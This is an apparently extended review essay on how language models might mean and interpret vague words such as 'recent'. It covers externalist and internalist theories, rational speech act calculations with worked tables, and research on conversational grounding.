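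They take the idea of a dominant source from the philosopher Gareth Evans and discuss his example of a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Decades later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old villagers who remember Turnip mistake the hermit for him. Younger villagers pick up the name and use it for the hermit. Once the old villagers have died, "Turnip" is the hermit's name, although the chain of speakers leads back to the young man. The idea of a dominant source explains the change, because by then nearly everything people believe about "Turnip" comes from the hermit.

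Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that many names have no single source. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has one vector for the name. Its training text may contain so many Muhammads that none is dominant. Or a famous boxer may be dominant, in which case the name would refer to him even when a chatbot is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

As with "bat", context can lead the model to represent a Muhammad with a bank account differently from a Muhammad with a world title. But the customer probably doesn't appear in the training data, and the model's information about him comes from the bank's records in the prompt. Cappelen and Dever's principle mentions only training, so it doesn't cover this information. If the principle were extended to information that arrives during a conversation, the customer would be the dominant source. But his name in the chatbot's reply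 would then refer to him because of that conversation, and the wider community would have supplied only the name.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that most effects don't represent their causes. To deal with this, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have proposed that a selection process such as training must also have given an internal state the function of carrying the information. On this view, a model's state could represent a drug if training preserved the state because it carried information about the drug.

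Externalism doesn't guarantee that a model's English means what a reader takes it to mean. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that a credit-scoring system which outputs "Lucie is high risk" need not mean that Lucie is high risk. Its words might express contents that no English sentence expresses, such as complex constraints on probabilities. They think people could still communicate with such a system to some extent by finding contents that are close enough. They present this as a possibility, not a finding about any actual model. For "recent", unfamiliar content might not be a great obstacle, since a probability distribution over ages may match what a user means better than an exact cutoff would.

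### Copied words and coined names

A photocopier has no intentions, but a photocopied biography of Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this fact to defend the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that language models are a cultural technology, like libraries or the printing press. On their account, the biographer's words have basic meaning, and the copy's words get derivative meaning from their causal connection to the original. Nobody has to supervise the copying, so if a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare.

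Language models often write new sentences, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how text can have derivative meaning without being a copy. They first consider a program that picks single words at random from a body of text. Each word is a copy, so its "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare. But if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the whole string means nothing, because the order of the words is a fluke. A second program takes a real sentence and swaps in another name. Its output "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence. Modern models, they suggest, preserve the intelligibility of their training text. These models write intelligible sentences because people wrote the intelligible sentences they were trained on, and they would have written gibberish if developers had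 trained them on gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against this suggestion with their example of English*, whose texts match ours but mean something else. They conclude that a model responds to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility and not to intelligibility itself. But a photocopier also prints the same marks whether the page is in English or English*, and they agree that photocopies have meaning. They say this is because a good copy preserves the meaning that the author's intentions gave the text, whereas a careless handwritten copy might not. If so, the example of English* isn't enough to refute the suggestion, and they need to show that a model's way of recombining text loses too much of the original meaning.

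Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that derivative meaning accounts for every case. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet in support of the third estate, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. "Marion Starlight" plausibly refers to Robespierre, but probably no text in the training data uses that name for him, so the model had no earlier reference to copy.

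Human intentions might also enter through the people who rated the model's answers, the developers who built it, the user who wrote the prompt or anyone who reads the reply. Lederman and Mahowald find difficulties with each. For instance, they think the name would still have referred to Robespierre if a random text generator had produced the same prompt, even though no user would have intended anything by it. They suggest a simpler explanation, that the model itself intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who finds that theory at all plausible should therefore treat the example as some evidence that models have intentions.

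One exchange with GPT-4 is weak evidence, and Lederman and Mahowald leave it to later work to check whether the name occurs in training data. Even so, the example illustrates how a word can acquire a reference during a conversation. Users do something similar with vague words. If a user writes "by recent I mean since the safety warning", nobody's earlier use of "recent" gave it that cut-off, so a model that follows her instruction can't have inherited the standard it uses.

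### Meaning from relations among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), that meanings consist in the relations among concepts, so a system can have them without any contact with the things that words refer to. A model could learn these relations from text, which contains a great deal of evidence about them. Philosophers call theories of this kind internalist because they locate meaning within the thinker.

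Logical words are the easiest case. Anyone who accepts "A and B" should accept A and accept B, and anyone who accepts both separately should accept "A and B". On one internalist theory, a speaker disposed to reason this way means *and* by "and", and so would a model with the same disposition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern. Its output is on exactly when both its inputs are on, but the circuit doesn't express conjunction, because its inputs aren't claims that could be true or false. So the pattern gives "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins already have meanings, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's sentences don't.

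"Recent" suits the internalist theory better than "Peano" does. It doesn't refer to an object, and much of what a competent speaker knows about the word is how it relates to "new", "last month" and "out of date". Such a speaker also knows that if a paper from March is recent, then a paper from May of the same year on the same subject is recent too. A model could learn this inference from text alone. But the inference is equally valid whether the limit is six months or ten years, so a model can reason correctly with "recent" without knowing which limit a particular user has in mind.

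### What a causal history leaves undescribed

Even if the externalists are right that a history connects the model's "Paris" with Paris, a user may be asking about Paris, Texas. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist history but objects that it makes reference look like a single link between a word and an object. Rhee argues that the externalist account doesn't describe the internal organisation that would let an inherited reference guide what a model does, or how context activates the relevant part of that organisation.

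Rhee proposes that each expression has a referential profile, which includes the descriptions speakers use to identify something, the things they distinguish it from, the inferences they draw about it and the corrections they accept. No speaker uses all of a profile at once. Speakers might draw on Paris's status as a capital in a geography lesson and its association with the Louvre in a conversation about art. Rhee suggests that training turns the traces of these profiles in human writing into distributed numerical patterns, and that the surrounding words reactivate the appropriate pattern. The model would then have a derivative form of reference, without human perception or memory.

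The proposal addresses the right problem, because a model that can't tell the two places apart will answer badly even if its words have a good causal history. But a profile covers so much that it is hard to say what behavior would show that a model lacked one. Rhee treats findings about models' internal states as indirect evidence and doesn't claim that they establish human reference. Profiles also come from what many speakers have in common, so they can explain how a model adjusts its interpretation of "recent" from geology to medicine, but not how it would find the limit that one doctor has in mind.

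### The same word with different cut-offs

Externalists mainly discuss names and nouns. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only nouns refer, which excludes "recent". But one can extend the externalist view to adjectives. A model that learns from English writing can inherit the rule that "recent" covers a period ending at the moment of speaking, though not the length of that period.

Suppose two doctors from the same language community send the same model the same request, "Summarise the recent papers on this drug." One last reviewed the literature eighteen months ago and wants whatever has appeared since. The other wants everything since the dosing guidelines changed six years ago. In Putnam's example, "water" refers to different things for speakers with the same beliefs because their surroundings differ. The doctors mean different periods by "recent" even though they belong to the same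 community, so the word's shared history can't explain the difference.

If the model summarises six years of papers for both doctors, it has misinterpreted the request of the one who wanted eighteen months, and she will have to pick out the papers she hasn't read from a summary mostly about ones she has. The model's words may still meet every externalist condition. The drug's name in the summary refers to the compound she asked about, and "recent" has its ordinary English meaning. In the notation for gradable words, the community supplies the relation recent(*x*, *d*) but not the value of *d* for this request.

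An externalist could try to argue that experts set the cut-off for "recent". Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to people who know about trees. No one is an expert on "recent" in general, but some workplaces have an official definition that people can defer to instead. If a hospital's rules for reviewing evidence define recent research as research from the last five years, a doctor there may mean exactly that by "recent research", even if she has forgotten the figure. Likewise, an engineer who tells an agent to "be careful with the database" may mean that it should follow the company's written procedure for changes. Her instruction would then be more exact than she could state from memory, and the agent could learn its content by reading the procedure. But this works only if she meant to defer to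 the procedure, and another engineer in the same office might use the same words to warn the agent about one fragile table.

The word's most common source in the training data is a worse guide. News reports, medical reviews and geology books use "recent" for periods ranging from hours to thousands of years. If most of the examples came from news reports, the dominant standard might be a few days. If the model read a doctor's request this way, the doctor would be in the same position as the bank customer who, on this theory, is confused with a boxer. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, and that this could leave the reference of its words indeterminate. Even a model that had learned only from doctors would have this difficulty with "recent", because one doctor can use different limits on different days.

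The sharp cut-off that epistemicists posit wouldn't help either. A doctor who is thinking of her last review has a different date in mind, so a summary that followed the community's hidden cut-off could still leave out half of what she wanted.

None of this refutes Mandelkern and Linzen, who distinguish what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to and make a claim only about the first. Cappelen and Dever's principle comes closer to covering what the user means if it is extended to include information from the conversation, as the bank customer's case seemed to require. Suppose that the doctor had earlier rejected a three-year-old paper as out of date. Her standard partly caused that remark, so the model now has information that comes from her standard. But the remark fits a limit of either one year or two, and to choose between them the model has to work out why she rejected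 the paper.

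## The view that understanding is inference about the speaker

Many linguists and cognitive scientists think that understanding a vague word consists of using evidence to infer what a cooperative speaker would have meant by it. If a doctor asks for recent papers on a drug and rejects a three-year-old one as out of date, the rejection is evidence of what she means by "recent". Her choice of words is also evidence, because she could have left out "recent" if she wanted every paper on the drug, or asked for this month's papers if she wanted only those. This view is about interpreters, so one can hold it without deciding whether a language model's own words refer to anything.

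The idea goes back to Grice, who argued in 1975 that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, informative and reasonably brief. If a colleague says that John ate some of the pizza, her listener will usually conclude that he left some, because otherwise she could have said "all". The conclusion depends on what she knows. If she saw only a plate with crumbs, she couldn't tell whether John had finished the pizza, and a listener who knows this has less reason to think he left any.

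### From maxims to a calculation

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation, now called the rational speech act model, or RSA. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, describe its usual form, which has three layers. At the bottom is an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who hears an utterance *u* and keeps only the states of the world *s* in which it is true:

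L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × T(*u*, *s*)

P(*s*) is the prior, meaning how probable the listener thought *s* was before hearing anything. T is 1 if the utterance is true in *s* and 0 if it is false. ∝ means "is proportional to", so calculating the right-hand side for every state and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

The speaker, S₁, knows the state and chooses an utterance by how likely it is to lead L₀ to that state, minus its cost C(*u*), such as the effort of a longer phrase:

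S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α(log L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)))

The number α measures how rational the speaker is. When it is high, she nearly always picks the best utterance. When α is 1 and no utterance has a cost, the formula reduces to S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ L₀(*s* | *u*).

The pragmatic listener, L₁, hears the utterance and reasons backwards to the state that probably led the speaker to choose it:

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S₁(*u* | *s*)

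Suppose a speaker has to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square with one word, and all three are equally likely. On hearing "blue", L₀ assigns probability 0.5 each to the blue square and the blue circle. Only "circle" identifies the circle for certain, so with α = 1 a speaker who means the circle says "circle" two times in three and "blue" one time in three. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" or "square" equally often, because either word leaves L₀ with an even chance of being right. On hearing "blue", L₁ compares these rates, 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the circle, and so assigns the blue square a probability of 0.6. If L₁'s prior made the circle more than one and a half times as likely as the blue square, the circle would be the better guess.

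When all states are equally likely beforehand, the speaker's formula rules out false utterances, favours utterances true of fewer states and penalises those that take more effort to produce. Scontras and colleagues match these three effects to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner.

Frank and Goodman tested an early version on sets of objects like these. They asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use for an object, and 263 others to bet on which object a speaker meant by a word. A third group bet on which object a speaker meant by a word the group didn't know, and these bets supplied the prior. When Frank and Goodman multiplied this prior by their formula for the speaker, the result correlated with the listeners' average bets at r = 0.99. Some of those bets were easy, such as ruling out a green square after hearing "blue". But the correlation was still 0.87 without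 the predictions of 0 and 100, and the prior alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19.

### An unknown threshold

Everyone agrees which of those objects are blue. With "recent", the listener also has to work out where the threshold lies. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman extended RSA to such words in papers of 2013 and 2017 by making the threshold, θ, a second unknown. "Heavy" is then true of a thing if its weight exceeds θ, and the listener infers the weight and the threshold together:

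L₀(*s* | *u*, θ) ∝ P(*s*) × T(*u*, *s*, θ)

S₁(*u* | *s*, θ) ∝ exp(α(log L₀(*s* | *u*, θ) − C(*u*)))

L₁(*s*, θ | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × P(θ) × S₁(*u* | *s*, θ)

L₁ computes how likely a speaker would have been to say "heavy" for each combination of weight and threshold. The prior over weights is different for elephants and backpacks, so the same formulas assign a heavy elephant a far greater weight than a heavy backpack.

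The prior here serves as the comparison class, which a listener may also have to infer. "That basketball player is tall" could compare the player with other players or with people in general. In a 2017 model, Michael Henry Tessler and others treated the class as another unknown. Basketball players are seldom short compared with people in general, so a listener who hears that one is short has reason to think the speaker is comparing him with other players.

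Lassiter and Goodman also use the uncertainty about θ to explain why the sorites argument is tempting. For any number of days *n*, the threshold for "recent" is very unlikely to fall between *n* and *n* + 1, so each step of the argument seems almost certain. But the small doubts add up over tens of thousands of steps, and a listener can be sure that at least one step is false. Lassiter and Goodman take this idea from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington.

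Their account treats the threshold as something the speaker has and the listener lacks. Qing and Franke (2014) start from the speaker's side instead, and propose that whether an adjective applies depends on the best way to use it in the context, given how the comparison class is distributed. Such a standard could exist even if the speaker had never thought about a cut-off.

### An invented example

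This example uses invented numbers. A colleague mentions a paper that is 1, 12 or 60 months old. The listener initially gives these ages probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The colleague knows the age and can either call the paper "recent" or say nothing about its age. "Recent" is true if the age is at most θ, which is equally likely to be 1, 12 or 60 months. Neither option has a cost, and α is 1.

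If θ is 1, "recent" leaves the literal listener with only the one-month-old paper, which gets a probability of 1. If θ is 12, "recent" leaves two ages whose priors sum to 0.5, so their probabilities become 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If θ is 60, the word excludes nothing, so the prior stays the same, as it does when the speaker says nothing.

The speaker chooses between saying "recent" and saying nothing. If the paper is one month old and θ is 12, the literal listener has a 0.4 chance of getting the age right after hearing "recent" and a 0.2 chance after silence. The speaker therefore says "recent" with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. The table shows this calculation for every combination of age and θ, followed by the pragmatic listener's steps.

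| | 1 month old | 12 months old | 60 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "recent" if θ = 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of "recent" if θ = 12 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chance of "recent" if θ = 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over the thresholds | 0.667 | 0.389 | 0.167 |
| Multiplied by the prior | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Divided by their total, 0.333 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Hearing "recent" has doubled the probability of the newest paper and halved that of the oldest.

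In a fast-moving field, new papers are more common, and the prior might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The literal listener's probabilities for θ = 12 are then 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The speaker gains less from saying "recent" about a new paper, because the listener already expected one.

| | 1 month old | 12 months old | 60 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "recent" if θ = 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
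| Chance of "recent" if θ = 12 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Chance of "recent" if θ = 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over the thresholds | 0.574 | 0.352 | 0.167 |
| Multiplied by the prior | 0.287 | 0.106 | 0.033 |
| Divided by their total, 0.426 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The rule for "recent" and the possible thresholds are the same in both fields. The listener reaches different beliefs only because she started with a different prior for each.

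A user who asks for recent papers is making a request, though, rather than describing a paper, and she may not know how old any of the papers are. Lassiter and Goodman's model doesn't directly cover her case because, as *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020) points out, their speaker is fully informed about the quantity. To carry out her request, the listener needs θ. In the slow-moving field, the calculation raises the probability that θ is 60 months from 0.33 to 0.50, since a colleague with a loose standard has more occasions to call a paper recent. But a user who wanted papers of every age would have had no reason to write "recent". Capturing this requires a model of a different speaker, who has a set of papers in mind and chooses between "recent papers" and "papers".

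### "Strong" in a game of tug-of-war

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a language model can produce readings like these without the formulas. It used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The prompt contained a short program describing a game of tug-of-war in which the players' strengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. The model had to translate sentences such as "Jack is strong" into code stating that Jack's strength is above some number.

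The researchers measured how probable each version of the code was under the model, with the threshold θ set from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. This gave a distribution over θ for each sentence. They also had 60 people, 30 in each of two experiments, read the sentences and set the threshold with a slider.

The model put most of the probability above 50 for "strong" and shifted it higher for "very strong". When the researchers asked how strong Jack was, its distributions resembled people's for all the sentences without negation, but for only half of those with negation, such as "not weak". It did worse when they asked how weak Jack was. It tended to set the threshold too high, and its answers resembled people's only for the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength".

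In the other experiment, the program described three leagues, with average strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 70 for professionals. Some sentences named Jack's league, while others used a synonym such as "novice" or an allusion such as "someone new to the game". The model's distribution resembled people's for 17 of the 18 sentences.

The test for resemblance was lenient, because the two distributions only had to be closer than they usually were after the researchers shuffled the thresholds at random. For each sentence, Lipkin and colleagues also used people's answers to the other sentences to adjust how sharply the model's distribution peaked. The prompt also stated the prior, which a user who asks for recent papers hardly ever does. The results are still good evidence that even an early model could adjust "strong" to a comparison class. Its trouble with "weak"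 is poor evidence of how current models behave.

### The Wavelength game

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tests language models with the game Wavelength. One player sees a target number between 0 and 100 on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold, and gives a short clue. The other player guesses the number. For a target of 70 on the hot–cold scale, one clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76.3 on average. The game has an advantage over sentences about Jack because the researchers know which number the clue-giver was trying to convey and can check each guess against it.

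The researchers chose 50 pairs of opposites and two targets for each pair, making 100 problems, and recruited 708 people. For each problem, participants wrote five clues and the researchers added one. Fifteen people guessed the target from each clue. The researchers kept the clue that brought guesses closest to the target, and 25 more people guessed from it.

The models came from seven families and ranged from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The researchers also applied RSA to both kinds of answer, with the language model as the literal listener. The model also supplied the alternative clues that a speaker might have given for other numbers.

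The largest models guessed almost as accurately as people. People's average guess missed the target by about 9 points. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters missed by 9.85 points when it reasoned step by step, and by 10.05 with RSA added. The best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with people's average guesses. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more accurate, but RSA did not significantly improve them further.

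The researchers first checked whether poor alternative clues were to blame by replacing each model's alternatives with those of a stronger or weaker model. For most models, this made little difference. They suspect that RSA could change little because the models concentrated their guesses on a few numbers. People's guesses were more spread out, so a model could match their centre while understating how much people differ. The models may also have been doing something like RSA already, since they often compared the clue with others in their written reasoning.

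Explicit inference did help when the models gave the clues. For each target, a model wrote 32 candidates, and the researchers reweighted them using this rule:

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ S₀(*u* | *s*) × L₀(*s* | *u*)

S₀ is how likely the model was to write the clue, and L₀ is how likely the same model is to guess the target from the clue. The table gives the average distance between guess and target for clues written by the Qwen model and by people.

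| Who guessed | Direct clue | Direct clue with RSA | Step-by-step clue | Step-by-step clue with RSA | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |

For a target of 60 on a scale from "short" to "long", the model's direct clue was "jeans", and people guessed 84.4 on average. With RSA it chose "novella", which brought the average guess to 49. The best human clue was "Hollywood movie", and people guessed 59.

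RSA reduced people's errors by roughly a fifth, but people still found its clues harder than the human ones. A researcher who relied on Qwen's own guesses would have wrongly concluded that RSA's clues were better, because RSA had picked them for a listener who interprets words as Qwen does. The comparison somewhat favours the human clues, because the researchers used people's guesses to choose each one as the best of six.

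### Matching the answer without the inference

A language model could do well in both experiments without reasoning about speakers. Lipkin and colleagues consider two explanations. The model might carry out the inference implicitly, or its training text might contain so many revealing uses of phrases like "very strong for a beginner" that it can produce a suitable reading without computing what else the speaker could have said. They think their results partly support the second explanation, since a learned shortcut could work for familiar phrases but fail when a negation requires more computation.

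In the invented example, the inference and a shortcut give similar results. A listener using the shortcut excludes every combination of age and threshold that would make "recent" false, but ignores the speaker's choice. In the slow-moving field, she ends with about 0.35, 0.35 and 0.29, while the pragmatic listener has 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. An experiment with 30 people and a slider could easily miss this difference.

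A better test would change one part of the inference. Suppose the colleague could also have said "brand new", which is true only of the one-month-old paper. A pragmatic listener who hears "recent" in the slow-moving field should now give the three ages probabilities of about 0.22, 0.45 and 0.32, because a colleague with a one-month-old paper would probably have used the stronger phrase. Researchers could give a language model the same phrases, with and without "brand new", and see whether its reading of "recent" shifts the same way. They could also tell it that the colleague was only guessing the paper's age. If its readings shifted correctly each time, a shortcut that ignored the speaker would be a much less plausible explanation. Probes of the model's internal states might then show whether it represents the alternative phrases.

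It is also unclear how often people make this inference. The correlation of 0.99 shows that Frank and Goodman's formula predicts average bets, but people may have chosen their bets in some other way. *On the Same Wavelength?* suggests that speakers and models can learn much of this skill in advance but sometimes still benefit from explicit reasoning. If people often understand "recent" by a learned shortcut, then a model's use of one isn't enough to show that it doesn't understand the word. There would be more reason to doubt the model's understanding if its shortcut failed whenever the speaker's situation was unfamiliar.

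### Where the priors and alternatives come from

In the invented example, adding "brand new" to the colleague's options cut the probability of the newest paper from 0.40 to 0.22. She could have used many other phrases, such as "from this year" or "the latest", and RSA doesn't specify which of them she considered. Scontras and colleagues call the choice of possible states and utterances one of the most important decisions a modeller makes. In a laboratory, the experiment's design often settles this choice, as when Frank and Goodman offered people a handful of words for three objects. Even then, they had to measure the prior because they couldn't calculate it in advance.

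"Be careful with the database" is much harder to model. An analyst has to list the worries the user might have, estimate how likely each one is and decide what else the user might have written. If the list leaves out the billing records, the analyst can't infer that the user meant them, even if every calculation is correct.

She may not be trying to convey a specific worry either, because people also say "be careful" out of habit or politeness. Some versions of RSA allow for speakers with social aims, such as someone who calls a friend's ugly haircut "an interesting look". The listener then also has to estimate how much the speaker cares about being informative.

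Language models can make this part of the theory easier to apply. In the Wavelength study, they supplied alternatives for open-ended clues, which had been difficult in earlier work with RSA. A model's training text also contains a lot about what goes wrong with databases and how people warn each other. But the assumptions then come from the model instead of the analyst, and they can also be wrong. For example, Qwen's assumptions about how people would interpret its clues were wrong.

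### Speakers in general and one speaker

The two doctors made identical requests but meant different periods by "recent". If a model applies RSA to both requests with the same prior, it must reach the same conclusion about both doctors, even if it calculates correctly.

RSA can use information about an individual speaker when it is available. Suppose the colleague in the invented example once said that a 60-month-old paper wasn't recent. If her standard hasn't changed, this rules out a threshold of 60 months. On hearing her say "recent" in the slow-moving field, the listener should now give the three ages probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The earlier remark shifts the listener's beliefs about as far as the word "recent" did. RSA explains how to use the remark, but the listener must have heard it or asked her.

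The Wavelength study gives little evidence about whether models can use such information. Its players made single guesses, whereas people who play the real game learn over many rounds how their partners think. The researchers also kept only the clue that other people understood best, which would tend to remove clues from anyone who thinks unusually. A model could therefore do well with a good picture of the average speaker, even if it could not adapt to a particular one.

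When a stranger makes a first request, the best available guide to what she means may be how the average speaker uses the word. It is then reasonable for a model to spread its probability estimate for her cut-off over one to five years. But if she has no cut-off in mind, there is none for the model to infer. She might settle on one only when she agrees to the model's suggestion of two years.

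## The view that speakers settle meaning together in conversation

A user who has no cut-off in mind when she asks for recent papers can acquire one during the conversation. Suppose it is 2026 and the model's list includes a paper from 2023. She says 2023 is too old. The model offers to keep to the last two years, and she moves on to ask about the doses in one of the remaining trials. She and the model now use "recent" more narrowly than English speakers generally do.

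Many psychologists and linguists think that people settle a good deal of meaning together in conversation. On this view, the exchange in which she rejects the 2023 paper can create her standard as well as reveal it, whereas if understanding is only inference, her rejection is just evidence of a standard she already had.

### Common ground

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the classic account of common ground in the 1970s. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view that common ground guides what speakers say and how they want others to interpret their words.

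One can picture the common ground as a set *C* of all the possible situations that fit what the parties jointly take for granted. When somebody makes a claim and the others accept it, the situations in which the claim is false drop out. If *p* is the set of situations in which it is true, then:

C_new = C ∩ p

The symbol ∩ means that only what the two sets have in common is kept. The claim is usually about the world. But the user and the model can both see that the paper dates from 2023, so "that one isn't recent" adds no information about its age. Instead, the remark narrows the possible standards for "recent", a use of vague words that the linguist Chris Barker analysed in 2002. If the cut-off could be one, two, four or six years, the remark rules out four and six, because a three-year-old paper would be recent under either. The agreement on two years then rules out the one-year cut-off.

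Common ground has to be mutual. A model could correctly guess that two years would suit the user and apply that limit without telling her, but she would have no reason to think it had done so. If the summary mentioned no older trials, she couldn't tell whether there were none or the model had left them out.

Assumptions can also enter the common ground without anyone stating them. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary answers "65", Peter will think that she believes France has a king. Linguists call it accommodation when a hearer adopts what a speaker takes for granted. Accommodation is often harmless, but if a user asks for papers "since the recent safety warning" and there was no warning, a model that simply lists papers will confirm her mistake.

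### Offering and accepting

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that asking a question takes more than uttering one. In a recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding and divide it into a presentation phase, in which Alan offers his words, and an acceptance phase, in which Barbara gives evidence that she has understood them. Her query belongs to the acceptance phase, which ends when she starts to answer and Alan accepts her answer as that evidence.

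How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. The speaker and hearer try to reach the point where both believe the hearer has understood well enough for current purposes, which Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. A user who is curious about a drug may accept any sensible reading of "recent", but one preparing a safety review will want to see the dates. An engineer who tells an agent to "be careful with the database" has good reason to want more than "OK" in reply.

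Barbara could have shown understanding with an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", by continuing to pay attention, or by going straight to a relevant next turn. A relevant next turn is often enough. When a user asks for recent papers and a model responds with a dated list, the list shows how the model interpreted "recent", and the user can object. The user and the model can therefore ground the word without a clarifying question.

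Making a first attempt and letting the user correct it may even take less effort overall. Clark and Brennan hold that people in conversation try to minimise their combined effort, not just their own. A speaker will often offer a rough phrase and let her partner help improve it, because finding a perfect phrase alone would take longer. "Recent papers" is such a phrase. A model can produce a list in seconds, and correcting it may take the user less effort than answering questions about dates. The method doesn't work if the first attempt does damage, as when an agent deletes the wrong table.

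### Conceptual pacts

The best-known evidence for the view comes from games in which people describe pictures to each other. Many of these games use tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) proposed a model in which one person offers a description, and the two repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. A pair may begin with a long description of a figure that resembles somebody skating and end up calling it "the ice skater".

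In *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996), Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark tested whether speakers keep such agreements after they stop needing them. One person described picture cards so that a partner could arrange a matching set in the same order. When the cards included several shoes, "shoe" wasn't enough, and people used a more exact name such as "penny loafer". Later the pair got a set with only one shoe. Many speakers kept saying "penny loafer", although "shoe" would now have been clear. In another experiment, speakers who changed partners partway through were less likely to keep the exact name. Brennan and Clark concluded that the pair had formed a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to think of the object. Such pacts differ between pairs, and people in two separate conversations had only about a 10 per cent chance of choosing the same term for the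 same object.

Saying "penny loafer" when "shoe" would do is fairly weak evidence of a pact, because people often give more detail than they need. The change in wording when speakers switched partners is better evidence, because a mere habit should have persisted. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) reports that people used fewer words specifically for the tangrams they had already discussed, so practice and tiredness don't fully explain why descriptions get shorter. As the title indicates, these agreements also carried over to new figures, much as a user might expect a two-year limit for one drug to apply to a similar drug.

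But a pact about a picture settles more than the user's remark about the 2023 paper does. Once both players call a figure "the ice skater", they know which figure it is. After the user rejects the 2023 paper, it is still unclear whether she would accept one from early 2024. The user and the model need a further step, such as a proposed limit of two years, and even then a paper that is two years and a week old may be worth mentioning.

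### Understanding without negotiation

People often understand words without any chance to negotiate their meaning. A library visitor who sees a shelf labelled "recent arrivals" knows roughly what to expect, though she has never discussed the label with the librarian. Clark and Brennan can allow for this, because they expect grounding to take a different form in letters than in conversation. But the visitor relies on how people generally use these words, and the collaborative view doesn't explain where that general use comes from in her case. It seems best to treat negotiation as a way of refining an initial reading.

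People also overestimate how much they share. In experiments that Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly published in 2002, speakers tried to convey one meaning of an ambiguous sentence and then judged whether the listener had understood. They tended to think they had succeeded more often than they had. If common ground requires mutual belief, people must sometimes act as if they have common ground when they don't.

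Sarkar and colleagues studied 200 chats between people solving problems with the Ubuntu operating system. In 61 per cent of the chats, annotators found at least one disruption that arose because the two people had different ideas of what they shared. In one, a helper's instruction began with the word "try", and the other person typed "try" into the computer as part of the command. Among chats that solved the problem, 53 per cent contained such a disruption. The researchers deliberately included more long chats than usual, and the annotators often disagreed about where a disruption was, so 61 per cent isn't a reliable estimate for conversation in general. Still, the disruptions show that human conversation is an imperfect standard for judging models.

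### The grounding gap

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, studied grounding acts, the conversational moves that check or show understanding. They looked at clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to a point where the supporter, teacher or persuader spoke next, and had it write the next message in that person's place. GPT-4 labelled the human and model messages. The model's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, 28 per cent of people's messages were follow-up questions, compared with 11 per cent of the model's.

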